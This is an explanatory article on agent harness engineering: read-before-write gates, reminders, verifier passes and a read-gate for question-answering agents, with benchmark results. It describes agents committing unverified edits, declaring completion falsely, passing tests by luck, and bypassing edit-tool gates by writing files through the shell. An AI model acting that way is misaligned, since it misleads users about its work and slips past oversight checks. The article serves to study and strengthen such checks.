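# Making AI agents inspect before they act: harness rules, prompts and verification passes

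## What an agent harness is and what counts as an unverified action

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task with tools. It searches files, runs commands, edits code or changes database records, and continues until it reports that it has finished. On its own, the model only turns text into more text. Engineers call the software around it the harness, or sometimes the scaffold. The harness gives the model its text, runs the tools and decides whether the run continues. *Harness engineering for coding agent users* (2026), a guide for software developers, summarizes this as "Agent = Model + Harness".

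Agents often change a file, update a customer's record or declare a job done without first looking at the material that would show whether the step was right. Developers have tried to prevent this with prompt instructions, harness rules that block the action, and second models that check the first model's work.

The same model can perform very differently in different harnesses. *Preventing Premature Commitment in Coding Agents with an Evidence-Conditioned Execution Layer* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5-mini on the same 500 programming tasks in two harnesses. The model solved 56.2% of the tasks in mini-swe-agent, a lightweight research harness, and 40.4% in Codex CLI, OpenAI's own coding agent.

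### The agent loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle that Codex CLI runs, and other agents follow much the same pattern:

1. The harness builds a prompt out of general instructions, descriptions of the available tools, a note on permissions and the working directory, and the user's request.
2. It sends the prompt to the model, which returns either a tool call (a structured request, for instance to print the contents of a file) or a message to the user.
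3. If the model has returned a tool call, the harness runs it.
4. The harness appends the call and its output to the prompt and goes back to step 2 with the longer text.
5. If the model has returned a message and no tool call, the harness treats the job as finished and hands control back to the user.

A trajectory is the full record of an agent's run, including every message, tool call and result. Apart from what it retained from training, the model has only the prompt to work from, so it can take account of a user's file only if an earlier step put the file's text in the prompt. An outsider can therefore read the trajectory and tell what was in the prompt when the agent made an edit.

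Every model has a maximum prompt length, counted in tokens (words or parts of words). When a conversation passes a set threshold, Codex replaces it with a shorter version. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes a harness that makes the same overflow check after each tool result. A file that the agent opened early in a long run may therefore remain in the prompt only as a line in a summary.

A harness can intervene at four places in this cycle. It can add text to the prompt at the start, inspect a tool call before running it, and add to the result or run its own check afterwards. It can also reject the closing message in step 5, which in the basic loop ends the run even if the message is false. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) describes a component for this last job, which checks whether the agent accomplished the task "rather than accepting the model's word".

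Many harnesses let users attach their own code at these places. Such code, called a hook, is a small program that the harness runs whenever a named event occurs, such as the start of a task, a tool call or the end of the task. According to *SemaClaw* (2026), a hook can log, modify or block the event without any change to the model.

### Commitment actions and unverified actions

Suppose a user asks an agent to fix `load_price`, a function in an online shop's code. The function raises an error when an item has no price, which crashes the catalogue page. The agent opens `prices.py`, the file that holds the function, and changes the function to return zero instead. This stops the crash, but the agent never opened `checkout.py`, which also calls `load_price` and relies on the error to stop customers from buying unpriced items. Customers can now get those items for free.

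Xu and colleagues call this pattern premature commitment. They divide a coding agent's actions into information-gathering actions, such as reading files, searching and running diagnostic commands, and commitment actions, such as editing source code and submitting the result. The same division works outside programming. A commitment action is any action that changes something or ends the task, including a database write or a final answer. An unverified action is a commitment action that, judging from the trajectory, the agent takes before it has observed the evidence the action depends on. The edit to `load_price` is unverified because the contents of `checkout.py` do not appear in the trajectory. It would be unverified even if `checkout.py` handled a price of zero correctly, because the agent would have had no grounds for assuming so.

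*Before Agents Decide* (Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan, 2026) takes the distinction between epistemic and pragmatic actions from the cognitive scientists David Kirsh and Paul Maglio, who drew it in 1994. Epistemic actions improve the basis for a choice, while pragmatic actions advance the task. Turning a whole Rubik's Cube to see its far side is epistemic, and turning one face of it is pragmatic. Liu and colleagues also point out that you can't tell an action's purpose from the action alone. A list of tool calls is not enough to establish that the agent ended up with better evidence.

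The definition is hard to apply because somebody has to decide what counts as "the evidence on which the action depends". Roh and Han (2026), in *Before Reasoning Can Fail*, study agents that answer questions from documents, and their main signal is the simplest case, an agent answering without having opened any document. Badertdinov and Golubev (2026), in *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, needed a rule that a program could apply to 143,209 trajectories. They record an "unverified termination" when an agent has changed the project's files and no recognised test passes afterwards, so an agent that checked its work only with a throwaway script counts as not having checked. Xu and colleagues have a language model draft conditions for each task separately, for example that the agent must inspect a function's callers before editing it. Only a condition of that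 kind would classify the `load_price` edit as unverified, because the agent had opened a file and the shop's tests might well have passed. Because these definitions differ, rates of unverified action from different studies can't be compared directly.

### Four strengths of intervention

The weakest intervention is an instruction in the prompt, such as "before you edit a function, open every file that calls it". Instructions are easy to add and can cover things that no program could check, like thinking about side effects, but they don't guarantee that the agent will comply. Roh and Han told an agent not to answer until it had read at least one passage. On MuSiQue, the hardest of their three question sets, it still answered without reading anything 48.1% of the time. The model was GPT-5-mini at its lowest reasoning setting, so the figure doesn't predict how a stronger model would behave.

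A reminder is text that the harness inserts during the run in response to something in the trajectory. Codex already does this when the working directory changes mid-conversation, appending a message about the change, as Bolin explains. In the shop example, the harness could wait until the agent has opened `prices.py` and then append a note that `checkout.py` also calls `load_price` and that the agent has not opened it. A developer can ensure that the note arrives at the right moment and correctly identifies what the agent has not opened, but the agent can still edit without opening it.

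A gate removes that freedom because it is a rule in the harness that rejects or postpones an action until a stated condition is met. For example, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a read-before-write rule that rejects edits to files the agent has not read. A gate guarantees that its condition is met before the action runs, so its usefulness depends on the condition the developer chooses. A read-before-write rule would have allowed the `load_price` edit because the agent had read `prices.py`, while a gate that required the agent to look at every caller would have stopped it.

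Even that stricter gate establishes only that the agent opened `checkout.py`, not that it noticed the line that depends on the error or understood what the line was for. Xu and colleagues write that the agent in their own system "may still misinterpret that evidence". A list of opened files also doesn't show whether their text is still in the prompt after the harness has shortened the conversation.

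Gates can also let unverified actions through. One that watches only the harness's edit tool misses changes that the agent makes by other means. Badertdinov and Golubev found that Claude Opus 4.7 made 92.4% of its recognised edits through the built-in tools when it ran in Claude Code. GPT-5.5 in Codex made only 30.9% of its edits that way and wrote most of the rest with short Python scripts. Some gates deliberately let actions through so that an agent cannot get stuck permanently. The one that Xu and colleagues built blocks an edit up to three times, then allows it and records what was missing. The opposite error is the false block, where a gate rejects a correct action. The agent then uses steps and tokens to satisfy the rule, and it may lose a good solution.

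The remaining option is a verifier pass, in which another model call or another agent reviews an action or result before the harness accepts it. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) distinguishes two ways of doing this for coding agents. The reviewer can compare candidate actions before each step, which improves decisions during the run but adds cost throughout, or it can choose among several finished attempts, which is too late to guide any of them. A reviewer can judge whether the new `load_price` still suits the code that calls it, which a file log doesn't show, but that judgment is an opinion and may differ from one call to the next. *Harness engineering for coding agent users* rates model-based review as slower, more expensive and less predictable than tests and other fixed checks, and warns that neither reliably catches a misdiagnosed problem or a misunderstood instruction.

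Developers often combine these. Xu and colleagues pair a gate with a running reminder of what the agent has yet to inspect. A harness can also make a reviewer's approval the condition of a gate, but the gate then guarantees only that the reviewer approved, so it is only as reliable as the reviewer's judgement.

### The benchmarks

Most of the evidence on these methods comes from a few standard sets of tasks. One of these, SWE-bench Verified, consists of 500 real bug reports and requests from GitHub, each with a snapshot of the project from that time. The agent has to change the code so that it passes tests the agent has not seen. People checked the tasks by hand, so the descriptions are clearer than those in an ordinary project.

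Terminal-Bench gives an agent a command line and a task, such as building a program or setting up a server. Automatic tests then check the state the agent left the machine in. The tasks are more varied than bug fixing, and a mistake can damage the environment the agent still has to work in.

In the airline part of tau2-bench, the agent plays a customer service representative and a second language model plays the customer. The agent can look up and change bookings but has to follow a written company policy. Scoring depends largely on whether the booking database ends in the correct state, so the agent can fail a task by changing a booking without looking up the fare rules.

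Answering a multi-hop question requires combining facts from more than one passage. Roh and Han quote a question about where Bess Taffel's husband died, which requires finding out who he was and then looking him up. The usual datasets are HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, all built on Wikipedia-style text. In Roh and Han's version, the agent has a search tool that returns short snippets and a read tool that opens the full passage, so it is easy to see whether the agent opened a passage before answering.

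### Inspecting and succeeding

Studies of these methods measure the rate of unverified actions and the success rate, which is the share of tasks that the agent solves in one attempt by the benchmark's own standard. Reducing unverified actions does not necessarily raise the success rate.

When Roh and Han tightened the wording of their prompt, the share of HotpotQA questions that the agent answered without reading fell from 21.8% to 12.4%, but accuracy stayed at 79.6%. Part of the reason is that the agent can often answer correctly from a snippet or the model's own memory. In a group of 215 HotpotQA questions that the agent had answered without opening a passage, 58.1% of the answers were correct, so making it read could help only with the rest.

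The agent may also inspect the wrong thing. In *Where Scientific Search Agents Fail*, Li and Zhao (2026) asked an agent to identify scientific papers from 540 descriptions and added a gate that made it look inside a candidate paper before it could search again or answer. With the gate, the agent made 27.4% more look-ups, but the number of questions on which it looked inside the correct paper rose only from 191 to 199, and the number it answered correctly stayed at 133. Inspecting also uses up steps. In one of Roh and Han's tests, on 100 questions with a model that already read reliably, a gate turned eight right answers into wrong ones, and in all eight cases the agent had run out of permitted steps.

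Agents can succeed without inspecting first. *AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,136 passing runs on tasks from SWE-bench Verified and classed 122 of them, or 10.7%, as "Lucky Passes". Nineteen of these were short runs with no verification step, and another 41 were partial fixes that passed because the tests did not cover the rest. The 10.7% is a rough figure because it depends on where the researchers drew the line on their own quality score. The `load_price` edit could pass in the same way as the partial fixes if the hidden tests exercise only the catalogue page.

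A buyer should care more about the success rate when tests are good and mistakes are easy to undo. But if an agent issues refunds or deletes data, habitually acting without checking first is a risk in itself, even if the agent scores well.

### Comparing two versions of an agent

To find out whether a gate or a prompt helps, researchers run the agent with and without it on the same tasks and compare the results task by task. This keeps differences in task difficulty from hiding a small effect. Xu and colleagues tested their gate this way with GPT-5-mini on SWE-bench Verified. Of the 500 tasks, both versions solved 272, only the agent with the gate solved 68, only the plain agent solved 9, and neither solved 151.

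The McNemar test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947, uses only the tasks on which the versions disagree. If the gate made no difference, each of those 77 tasks would be as likely to fall on one side as on the other, like the toss of a coin. With *b* tasks won and *c* tasks lost, the chance of a split at least this uneven is

$$p = 2\sum_{k=0}^{\min(b,c)} \binom{b+c}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{b+c}$$

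with any result above 1 counted as 1. For 68 against 9, it comes to about two in a trillion. Luck of that sort is not a serious explanation for the gain of 11.8 percentage points.

In Li and Zhao's experiment, the agent with the gate got 60 questions right that the agent without it got wrong, and the reverse happened on another 60. The test found no sign of a difference in accuracy. An unknown part of those 120 changes is noise, because Li and Zhao ran each version only once and an agent can succeed and fail on the same question in two identical runs. The counts therefore don't show how many questions the gate itself helped or harmed.

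## Edit tools that refuse files the agent has not read

The simplest gate for a coding agent is the read-before-write rule, which rejects edits to files the agent has not read. It takes little code because the harness already runs every read and edit made through its own tools. It also needs no second model and no judgement about what the task depends on.

The rule has two purposes, which need different checks. The first is to stop the agent from editing a file whose contents it does not know. The second is to protect changes that a person, a formatting program or another agent made after the agent last read the file.

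Claude Code has had several versions of the rule, and Anthropic's *Tools reference* describes the current one. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a stricter version in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*. It is part of a research harness they built to measure what individual components contribute.

### Recording reads and checking edits

When an agent in Fan and colleagues' harness reads a file, the harness makes an entry for it. The entry records whether the agent read the whole file. The harness also uses a content hash, a short fingerprint computed from the text, to detect later changes. When the agent asks for an edit, the harness runs checks that look roughly like this:

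```
if the file has no entry, or only a partial one:
    reject: "read the whole file first"
if the file's hash no longer matches the entry:
    reject: "the file has changed, read it again"
if the old text does not appear exactly once:
    reject: "text not found" or "text is ambiguous"
make the change and update the entry
```

Suppose the agent in the shop example tries to edit `prices.py` after seeing only its name in a crash report. The harness rejects the edit and adds the error to the prompt, so the model can read the file and try again. The rejection uses up a step but does not end the run.

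Claude Code checks a file's timestamp before its content. *Why Claude Code's Edit Tool Doesn't Mangle Your Files*, which analyzes the tool as it was before Anthropic relaxed the rule, describes two comparisons between the file's modification time and the agent's last read. The harness makes the first comparison before it asks the user to approve the edit, so that nobody reviews a change that would fail anyway. The user may take several minutes to answer, and the file can change in that time. Programmers call this kind of problem a time-of-check to time-of-use race, because something that was true when a program checked it may no longer be true when the program relies on it. The harness therefore compares again after the approval and writes immediately, with no other work of its own in between.

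Timestamps are quick to compare but can mislead, because cloud storage services and antivirus programs sometimes update a file's modification time without changing its text. In the version that the analysis describes, if the times differed and the agent had read the whole file, Claude Code compared the text as well. It allowed the edit if the text was the same.

### What counts as a read

Fan and colleagues accept only a complete read. The agent must start at line 1 and request a range that covers the entire file; the default is 2,000 lines. Search results and the output of shell commands such as `cat` do not count. Claude Code also used to refuse edits after a partial read. *Why Claude Code's Edit Tool Doesn't Mangle Your Files* gives two reasons: the text to be replaced might also occur in a part the agent has not seen, and the agent may not know the code around the edit.

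The strict condition works poorly for large files. In Fan and colleagues' harness, the read tool refuses files above a size limit and suggests shell commands that print part of the file. Those commands do not create an entry, so the agent can't use the edit tool on the file and has to change it through the shell, where the rule does not apply. The harness also cuts tool results to 24,000 characters, but its test for a complete read checks only the range the agent requested. A long file could therefore count as fully read even though part of its text never reached the prompt.

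Claude Code has relaxed its rule that an agent must read a file before editing it. In May 2026, Anthropic (2026) began to accept views of a file through `head` and `tail`, shell commands that print its beginning or end, and listed the change under "fewer spurious tool errors". *Claude Code v2.1.159 to v2.1.160 Major Updates* (Ishikawa, 2026) reports that a search of a single file with `grep` began to count at the start of June. A search that prints one matching line therefore satisfies the rule, but a call to the ordinary read tool does not if the file is too long and the tool returns only the first page.

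In Fan and colleagues' harness, an edit through the edit tool updates the file's entry, so the agent can make several edits in a row without reading the file again. This is reasonable because the agent has read the old text and written the new text. Changes through the shell do not update the entry. If the agent rewrites `prices.py` with a script and then tries to use the edit tool, the harness rejects the edit because the file's hash no longer matches the entry, even though only the agent has changed the file.

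Claude Code can also hand part of a job to a sub-agent, which normally has a separate prompt and returns only its final text to the parent agent that started it. Anthropic requires the read to happen in the current conversation, which suggests that a sub-agent's reads don't count for the parent, though Anthropic doesn't say so explicitly. They shouldn't count, because if a sub-agent reads `checkout.py` and reports that it handles missing prices, the parent still hasn't seen the code.

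A file's read entry can also outlast its text in the prompt. When a run grows long, Fan and colleagues' harness replaces old tool results with short notes that give their length, but it keeps the read entries for the whole session. The agent can then pass the check for a file whose text is no longer in its prompt. It has a tool for recovering the removed text, but no agent called it in the runs that compared the full tool set with a bare shell. The agents could still have opened the file again. A harness could prevent this problem by deleting a file's read entry whenever it removes the file's text.

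### Matching the old text

Many edit tools work by exact-string replacement. The agent supplies a passage from the file and a replacement. In Claude Code, the old passage must match the file character for character, including spaces, and must occur only once unless the agent asks to replace every occurrence. The edit fails if the agent invented the passage or if somebody has rewritten it since the agent read it.

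This is a weaker check on whether the agent has inspected the file, because the agent can get the passage from somewhere else. A Python crash report usually prints the line that raised the error. If the user pastes one into the request, the agent can copy that line from `load_price` and replace it without seeing the rest of the function. It could also copy the line from a search result, or recall it from training if the project is well known. A match shows that the agent has the right text for the passage, but not whether it knows the surrounding code.

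Unlike a read record, exact matching compares the agent's text with the file's current contents, so it does not depend on clocks or reject an edit because somebody changed an unrelated paragraph. It can still wrongly block an edit when the model copies a passage imperfectly. For example, Claude Code's read tool prints line numbers, and models sometimes include them in the passage they want to replace. According to *Why Claude Code's Edit Tool Doesn't Mangle Your Files*, the harness strips the numbers before it looks for a match.

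Developers who build their own harness may have only an exact-match check. Anthropic's 2025 documentation for the text editor tool it supplies to them calls for the text being replaced to match the file exactly and advises making sure that it occurs only once, but does not require viewing the file first. Developers write the code that carries out the edits, so they would have to add a record of which files the agent has read.

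### Uninformed edits and overwritten work

Zed, a code editor with a built-in agent, includes advice to read the file first in its edit tool's description, which the model receives with the prompt. In one version of the tool's source file, *edit_file_tool.rs*, the code does not enforce this advice. It compares the file's modification time with the time recorded at the agent's last read, but if no read is recorded, it skips the comparison and proceeds with the edit.

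The same code in Zed enforces protection for other people's work, although reading first is only an instruction. It refuses an edit if the file has changed since the agent read it, or if the user has unsaved changes in the editor. For unsaved changes, the agent gets an error message with instructions to stop and ask the user to save the file. An agent that read the file an hour ago therefore has to pass a timestamp check that does not apply to an agent that never opened it.

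Claude Code moved towards Zed's arrangement during 2026. The full requirement to read before editing now applies only to Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and older models. Newer models may edit an unread file if the read tool is available and reading the file does not require the user's permission. Anthropic introduced this for edits in version 2.1.208 and extended it to overwriting whole files in version 2.1.228. From version 2.1.208, Claude Code can also edit a file that has changed since it was last read, provided the passage being replaced still matches exactly and unambiguously and reading the file needs no permission. The result then includes a note that the file contains other changes.

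| Harness | Agent has never read the file | File has changed since the agent read it |
|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues' harness | Refuses the edit | Refuses the edit |
| Claude Code, older models | Refuses the edit | Accepts an exact, unambiguous match |
| Claude Code, newer models | Usually accepts an exact, unambiguous match | Accepts an exact, unambiguous match |
| Zed, in the version described | Accepts the edit | Refuses the edit |

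Anthropic accepts edits to changed files because, it argues, matching against the current text keeps them safe. That is a good argument about other people's changes, since the tool alters only the passage the agent has quoted, but a much weaker one about uninformed edits, for the reasons above. Overwriting a whole file doesn't require matching an old passage, so an agent with a newer model can replace a file it has never opened, although it can't do so after a read that returned only the first page.

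The split by model suggests Anthropic thinks that newer models need the rule less, or that the extra errors hinder them more than the rule helps. The *Tools reference* gives no measurements to test either explanation.

When several agents work on the same project, checking only the edited file can miss conflicts. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) describes a system called STORM that gives every file a version number. An agent receives this number when it reads a file, and must state which version it expects to change when it writes. STORM also checks whether the other files the agent has read have changed. Suppose one agent reads `prices.py` and `checkout.py`, and another then changes `checkout.py`. STORM can reject the first agent's edit to `prices.py` because that agent read an old version of `checkout.py`. This works only if the first agent opened `checkout.py`,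 and STORM does not make agents read more files.

### Edits that the rule does not cover

The rule misses edits that an agent makes through the shell, as GPT-5.5 often did in Codex. Fan and colleagues state that their harness does not track which files a shell command touches, and agents can rely heavily on the shell even when they have file tools. With the full tool set, Mistral-Medium-3.5 sent 40.4% of its actions through the shell on SWE-bench Verified and 71.9% on Terminal-Bench. Many of those actions were tests or searches, so the share that evaded the rule was smaller, but a log of the edit tool would still give an incomplete account of what the agent did. A harness could compare the project's files before and after every command, but it would detect an edit to an unread file only after the agent had made it. Preventing such edits would require stopping the shell from writing to project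 files, which would also block many ordinary build commands.

The rule also covers only the file the agent wants to change, so it would have allowed the `load_price` edit. Fan and colleagues' analysis of failed runs suggests that this limit matters more for stronger models. They used GPT-5.5 to find the earliest stage at which each unsolved SWE-bench run went wrong. With the full tool set, the largest of Nvidia's three Nemotron-3 models first failed at writing the patch in 64.9% of its unsolved runs, and at finding the right file in only 16.4%. The figures for Mistral-Medium-3.5 were similar, at 60.3% and 16.0%. An agent that finds the right lines but writes a bad fix has usually looked at the file already. It may have misunderstood the code or missed something elsewhere in the project.

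The smallest Nemotron-3 model failed to find the right file in 56.3% of its unsolved runs. The rule would not help much there either, because an agent can read all of the wrong file and then edit it without breaking the rule.

### When the agent keeps retrying

A rejection helps only if the agent then reads the file. Some agents instead resend the same edit, and the harness rejects it again because the file has not returned to its old state. Repeated attempts can use up a large part of the agent's budget.

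Sometimes the harness wrongly rejects an edit to a file the agent has just read. anandgupta42 (2026), in *fix: eliminate stale file race condition and fix error misclassification*, traced 54% of about 4,500 validation errors over two days to a stale-file check in a coding agent derived from OpenCode, an open-source project. The harness recorded the time of each read from the computer's clock, then compared it with the file system's modification time. The two clocks can differ on network drives and in Linux running inside Windows, so a file could appear to have changed after the agent read it. The median gap was 651 milliseconds, but the harness allowed only 50. One user's agent retried 782 times on a single file.

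The fix was to record the file's own modification time at each read and raise the tolerance to two seconds. With the wider tolerance, the check can miss a real change made within two seconds of the version the agent read. A content hash avoids the clock problem, but it also changes when a formatter only adjusts spacing. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) examines how guards on agents that manage computing infrastructure can likewise reject an action because something changed, even though the action would still have been correct.

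A harness can also limit the damage from repeated errors. Fan and colleagues' harness inserts a reminder after five identical calls in a row and ends the run after eight identical calls that fail. It only counts calls as identical if their arguments match exactly, so an agent that changes one character in each attempt starts a new count.

*Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* describes STORM, a system that gives a more helpful rejection. Along with the error, STORM returns the file's current text and a comparison showing what changed since the agent's last read, so the agent has this evidence in its prompt even if it would not have thought to look. STORM also briefly reserves the file for that agent so that two agents do not keep invalidating each other's edits.

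### A full tool set against a bare shell

Fan and colleagues ran four models with two sets of tools. The full set included a shell and tools for reading, searching, editing and fetching web pages. The bare set removed the file, search and web tools, so the models could work on the project only through the shell. Three were Nemotron-3 models with 30, 120 and 550 billion parameters, and the fourth was Mistral-Medium-3.5, with 128 billion. Each model attempted every task once with each set, with a limit of 300 steps and the same settings for planning and for shortening the conversation.

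The results on the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified were as follows:

| Model | Success rate, full tool set | Success rate, bare shell | Cost per task, full tool set | Cost per task, bare shell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2% | 10.2% | $0.09 | $0.03 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0% | 42.4% | $0.34 | $0.35 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8% | 69.4% | $2.33 | $1.11 |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 68.6% | 45.4% | $3.14 | $1.72 |

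The difference was significant for every model except Nemotron-3 120B (McNemar test, corrected for the number of comparisons). On Terminal-Bench, the full tool set again helped the 30B model, which solved 13.5% of the tasks with it and 3.4% without it. The 550B and Mistral models did better with the bare shell, by 5.6 and 6.7 percentage points, but with only 89 tasks, those two differences could be due to chance.

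This comparison does not isolate the effect of the read-before-write rule, because the full tool set also adds other tools, different instructions on how to use them, and an automatic check for errors after edits to Python files. Fan and colleagues describe the comparison as a bundled change to the whole interface. Both versions of the prompt also told the agent that it must read an existing file before modifying it, so the bare-shell agent had the instruction but nothing that enforced it.

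The failed runs point to causes other than the rule. With only the bare shell, the 30B model often called tools that did not exist, and 66% of its Terminal-Bench runs ended after such a call. Mistral-Medium-3.5 finished 32.8% of its bare-shell runs on SWE-bench without editing any file, compared with 1.2% when it had the full tool set. The rule applies only to edits, so it can't explain runs in which the agent never tried to edit a file.

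Leaving those runs out removes most of Mistral's disadvantage. Among the runs that edited a file, Mistral solved about 69% with the full tool set and 68% with the bare shell. For the 30B model, the figures are about 35% and 40%. These comparisons are rough, because with the bare shell the agent may have reached an edit only on the easier tasks, but nothing in them suggests that enforced reading produced better edits.

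The 550B model did better with the bare shell, where it combined several operations in one command and made 32% fewer tool calls. It also made bigger changes at a time, with a median largest edit of 54 lines compared with 18. These larger steps could explain both the lower cost and some of the gain in success, so the result doesn't show that the rule did harm. It does show that a strong model can do well on these tasks with only an instruction to read first.

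### Testing the rule on its own

No published experiment appears to isolate the effect of the read-before-write rule. Fan and colleagues' harness would be a good place to test this, by removing only the rule and keeping the full tool set, the prompts and the Python checks.

In the version without the rule, the harness should allow the edits that the rule would have rejected, but log them. The log would show how often agents edit unread files without the rule. Counting how many of those edits came from runs that passed the benchmark's tests would give a first estimate of false blocks. The harness should also compare files before and after each shell command, since some agents may respond to the rule by editing files through the shell instead.

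The check for unread files and the check for files that have changed since the agent read them need separate switches. SWE-bench Verified can properly test only the first, because nobody else works on the project during a run. To test the second, researchers would need tasks in which a formatter, a person or another agent changes files while the agent is working.

The effect on the success rate may be too small to detect with 500 tasks. *Why Claude Code's Edit Tool Doesn't Mangle Your Files* reports that the model almost always reads a file before editing it anyway. Suppose an agent edits an unread file on 10 of the 500 tasks. If the rule affects only those tasks, it can raise the success rate by at most two percentage points. For the difference to be significant at the 5% level in a McNemar test, the rule would have to turn at least six failures into successes and no successes into failures.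 Ordinary variation between runs could easily hide a difference of that size, so the researchers would have to repeat each task several times and concentrate on tasks where agents are known to edit without reading.

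## Requiring a search agent to read a source before it answers

Roh and Han isolated the effect of requiring a search agent to read a source before it answers, a kind of test the read-before-write rule still lacks. They added this one gate to an agent that answers questions from documents, and left the model, the search tool and the step limit unchanged. They also tested a firmer instruction, and a harness that inserts a passage without waiting for the agent to open one. Comparing these shows whether enforcement does anything that wording or extra text would not.

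READ-GATE is a harness rule that rejects an answer if the agent submits it before reading any passage, and the run then continues. Once the agent has read at least one passage, the gate does nothing.

### One question, step by step

One HotpotQA question asks which of two roller coasters, Steel Venom or Wicked Twister, is farther north. With the gate in place, an agent that tends to skip reading goes through these steps:

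1. The agent searches the collection. The search tool combines matching by keyword with matching by meaning and returns five passages, each shown as an identifier and a short snippet.
2. The agent submits an answer based on the snippets or on what the model remembers from training.
3. The harness sees that the agent has read nothing and rejects the answer. It appends a message that begins "You attempted to answer before reading any evidence" and tells the agent to open a promising passage.
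4. The agent chooses a passage and reads its full text.
5. The agent can now answer, or it can search and read further.

When Roh and Han ran this question with the gate, the agent read passage 29 and answered "Wicked Twister", which is correct according to the dataset.

Reading any one passage satisfies the gate for the rest of the run, even though these questions usually need more than one.

The agent's original prompt required it to read a source before answering, unless a snippet contained the exact answer and matched the subject of the question. The gate has no such exception, so it can reject an answer that the prompt allowed.

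### Accuracy and overhead

Roh and Han used 1,000 questions from each of HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, and gave every version of the agent the same questions. The model was GPT-5-mini at minimal reasoning effort, with at most ten steps per question. These were the shares of correct answers:

| Question set | Original prompt | Firmer instruction | Inserted passage | READ-GATE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
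| HotpotQA | 79.6% | 79.6% | 79.5% | 82.8% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 64.4% | 61.6% | 57.0% | 69.7% |
| MuSiQue | 34.2% | 37.4% | 38.1% | 43.6% |

The gate raised accuracy on the three question sets by 3.2, 5.3 and 9.4 percentage points. These gains are very unlikely to be due to chance, since even the smallest has a McNemar p-value of about two in ten million. GPT-5-mini also graded the answers, which could have favoured one version, so Roh and Han had Gemini 2.5 Pro regrade a sample of 450. The two graders disagreed on only 17, and accuracy was still higher with the gate on all three sets.

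Answers given without reading a source fell from 21.8% to 0.3% on HotpotQA, from 26.4% to 0.3% on 2WikiMultiHopQA and from 65.5% to 3.8% on MuSiQue. The remaining ones probably came from runs that reached the step limit before the agent opened a source.

The effect is much larger on the questions that the agent had answered without reading when the harness allowed it. Forcing a read raised accuracy on these questions by 14.9 points in HotpotQA (215 questions), 19.9 points in 2WikiMultiHopQA (261 questions) and 14.9 points in MuSiQue (617 questions).

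The agent had answered about 374 of those 1,093 questions correctly, so roughly a third of the answers the gate would reject were right. Rejecting a correct answer does less harm here than it might elsewhere, because the agent can open a passage and resubmit the same answer.

The gate changed whether the agent read, but apparently not how well it used what it had read. Roh and Han compared 1,863 pairs of runs, one with the gate and one without, in which the agent read something both times. They found no difference in how often it opened a relevant passage and still answered wrongly.

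The overhead was small on HotpotQA and considerable on MuSiQue, where the gate had to intervene most often:

| Question set | Reads per question, without and with the gate | Steps per question, without and with the gate | Retrieved tokens per question, without and with the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.81 and 1.03 | 3.07 and 3.63 | 8,227 and 9,011 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 0.77 and 1.06 | 3.54 and 4.32 | 12,721 and 14,783 |
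| MuSiQue | 0.35 and 1.00 | 2.90 and 4.97 | 9,711 and 14,192 |

On MuSiQue, the gate rejected an average of 0.89 answers per question, which is higher than the share of questions on which the agent had previously skipped reading. So the agent must sometimes have tried to answer again before opening anything.

Some of the remaining extra steps were searches. Subtracting the reads, the rejections and the final answer from the MuSiQue step counts leaves about 1.6 searches per question without the gate and 2.1 with it. An agent may learn a name from one passage that it needs for its next search, which would help on questions that link several facts. But the agent read only one passage per MuSiQue question on average, about the minimum the gate requires.

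### Why the instruction fell short

The firmer instruction, which dropped the exception for snippets, reduced answers given without reading a source by far less than the gate did. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the share of these answers fell only from 26.4% to 20.7%. Accuracy fell by 2.8 points there and rose by 3.2 points on MuSiQue. The gate did significantly better than the instruction on all three benchmarks.

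The instruction fell short partly because the agent often ignored it. If each additional read had helped as much as a forced read did on the questions where the agent had skipped reading, the instruction would have added about 1.4 points on HotpotQA, 1.1 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 2.6 on MuSiQue. The MuSiQue result fits this estimate well, and ordinary variation could explain why the HotpotQA score didn't change. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the instruction seems to have done some harm that offset the benefit of more reading, but Roh and Han do not explain what it was.

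A single rejection may not be enough either. *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) gave models questions about molecules and a tool that could answer them. In one version, the harness rejected an answer once if the model had not called the tool. This raised the share of runs with a tool call from 84% to 99% for Qwen3-8B and from 50% to 77% for Phi-4, but only from 89% to 91% for Llama-3.1-8B. READ-GATE applies to every attempt to answer, which probably explains why so few answers got through before the agent had read a source.

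### Does the agent have to choose to read?

If the gate works only because it adds text to the prompt, inserting a source's text should work as well as rejecting the answer. Roh and Han tested this with a harness that also stepped in when the agent tried to answer without having read anything. It appended the full text of the top search result as a user message and let the agent continue.

This worked much less well. Accuracy barely changed on HotpotQA, fell by 7.4 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA, and rose by 3.9 points on MuSiQue, less than half the gate's gain there.

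On the roller coaster question, the agent received the text of passage 29, the same passage it had read under the gate. Instead of answering, it gave thanks for the additional context and asked whether it should re-evaluate. On HotpotQA, the agent answered 53 questions correctly with the gate but incorrectly with the inserted passage. In 21 of those incorrect cases, it gave this kind of conversational reply. Correct answers to all 21 would have closed 2.1 points of the 3.3-point gap between the two versions. Much of the problem on HotpotQA may therefore have been that the passage looked like a remark from the user.

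Roh and Han checked this on 500 MuSiQue questions by adding a version in which the harness fabricated a read call and presented the passage as its result. Accuracy was 34.8% with no intervention, 39.2% with the passage in a user message, 40.0% with the fabricated call and 43.0% with the gate. Presenting the passage as a tool result rather than a user message made little difference, and accuracy with the gate was still 3 points higher than with the fabricated call.

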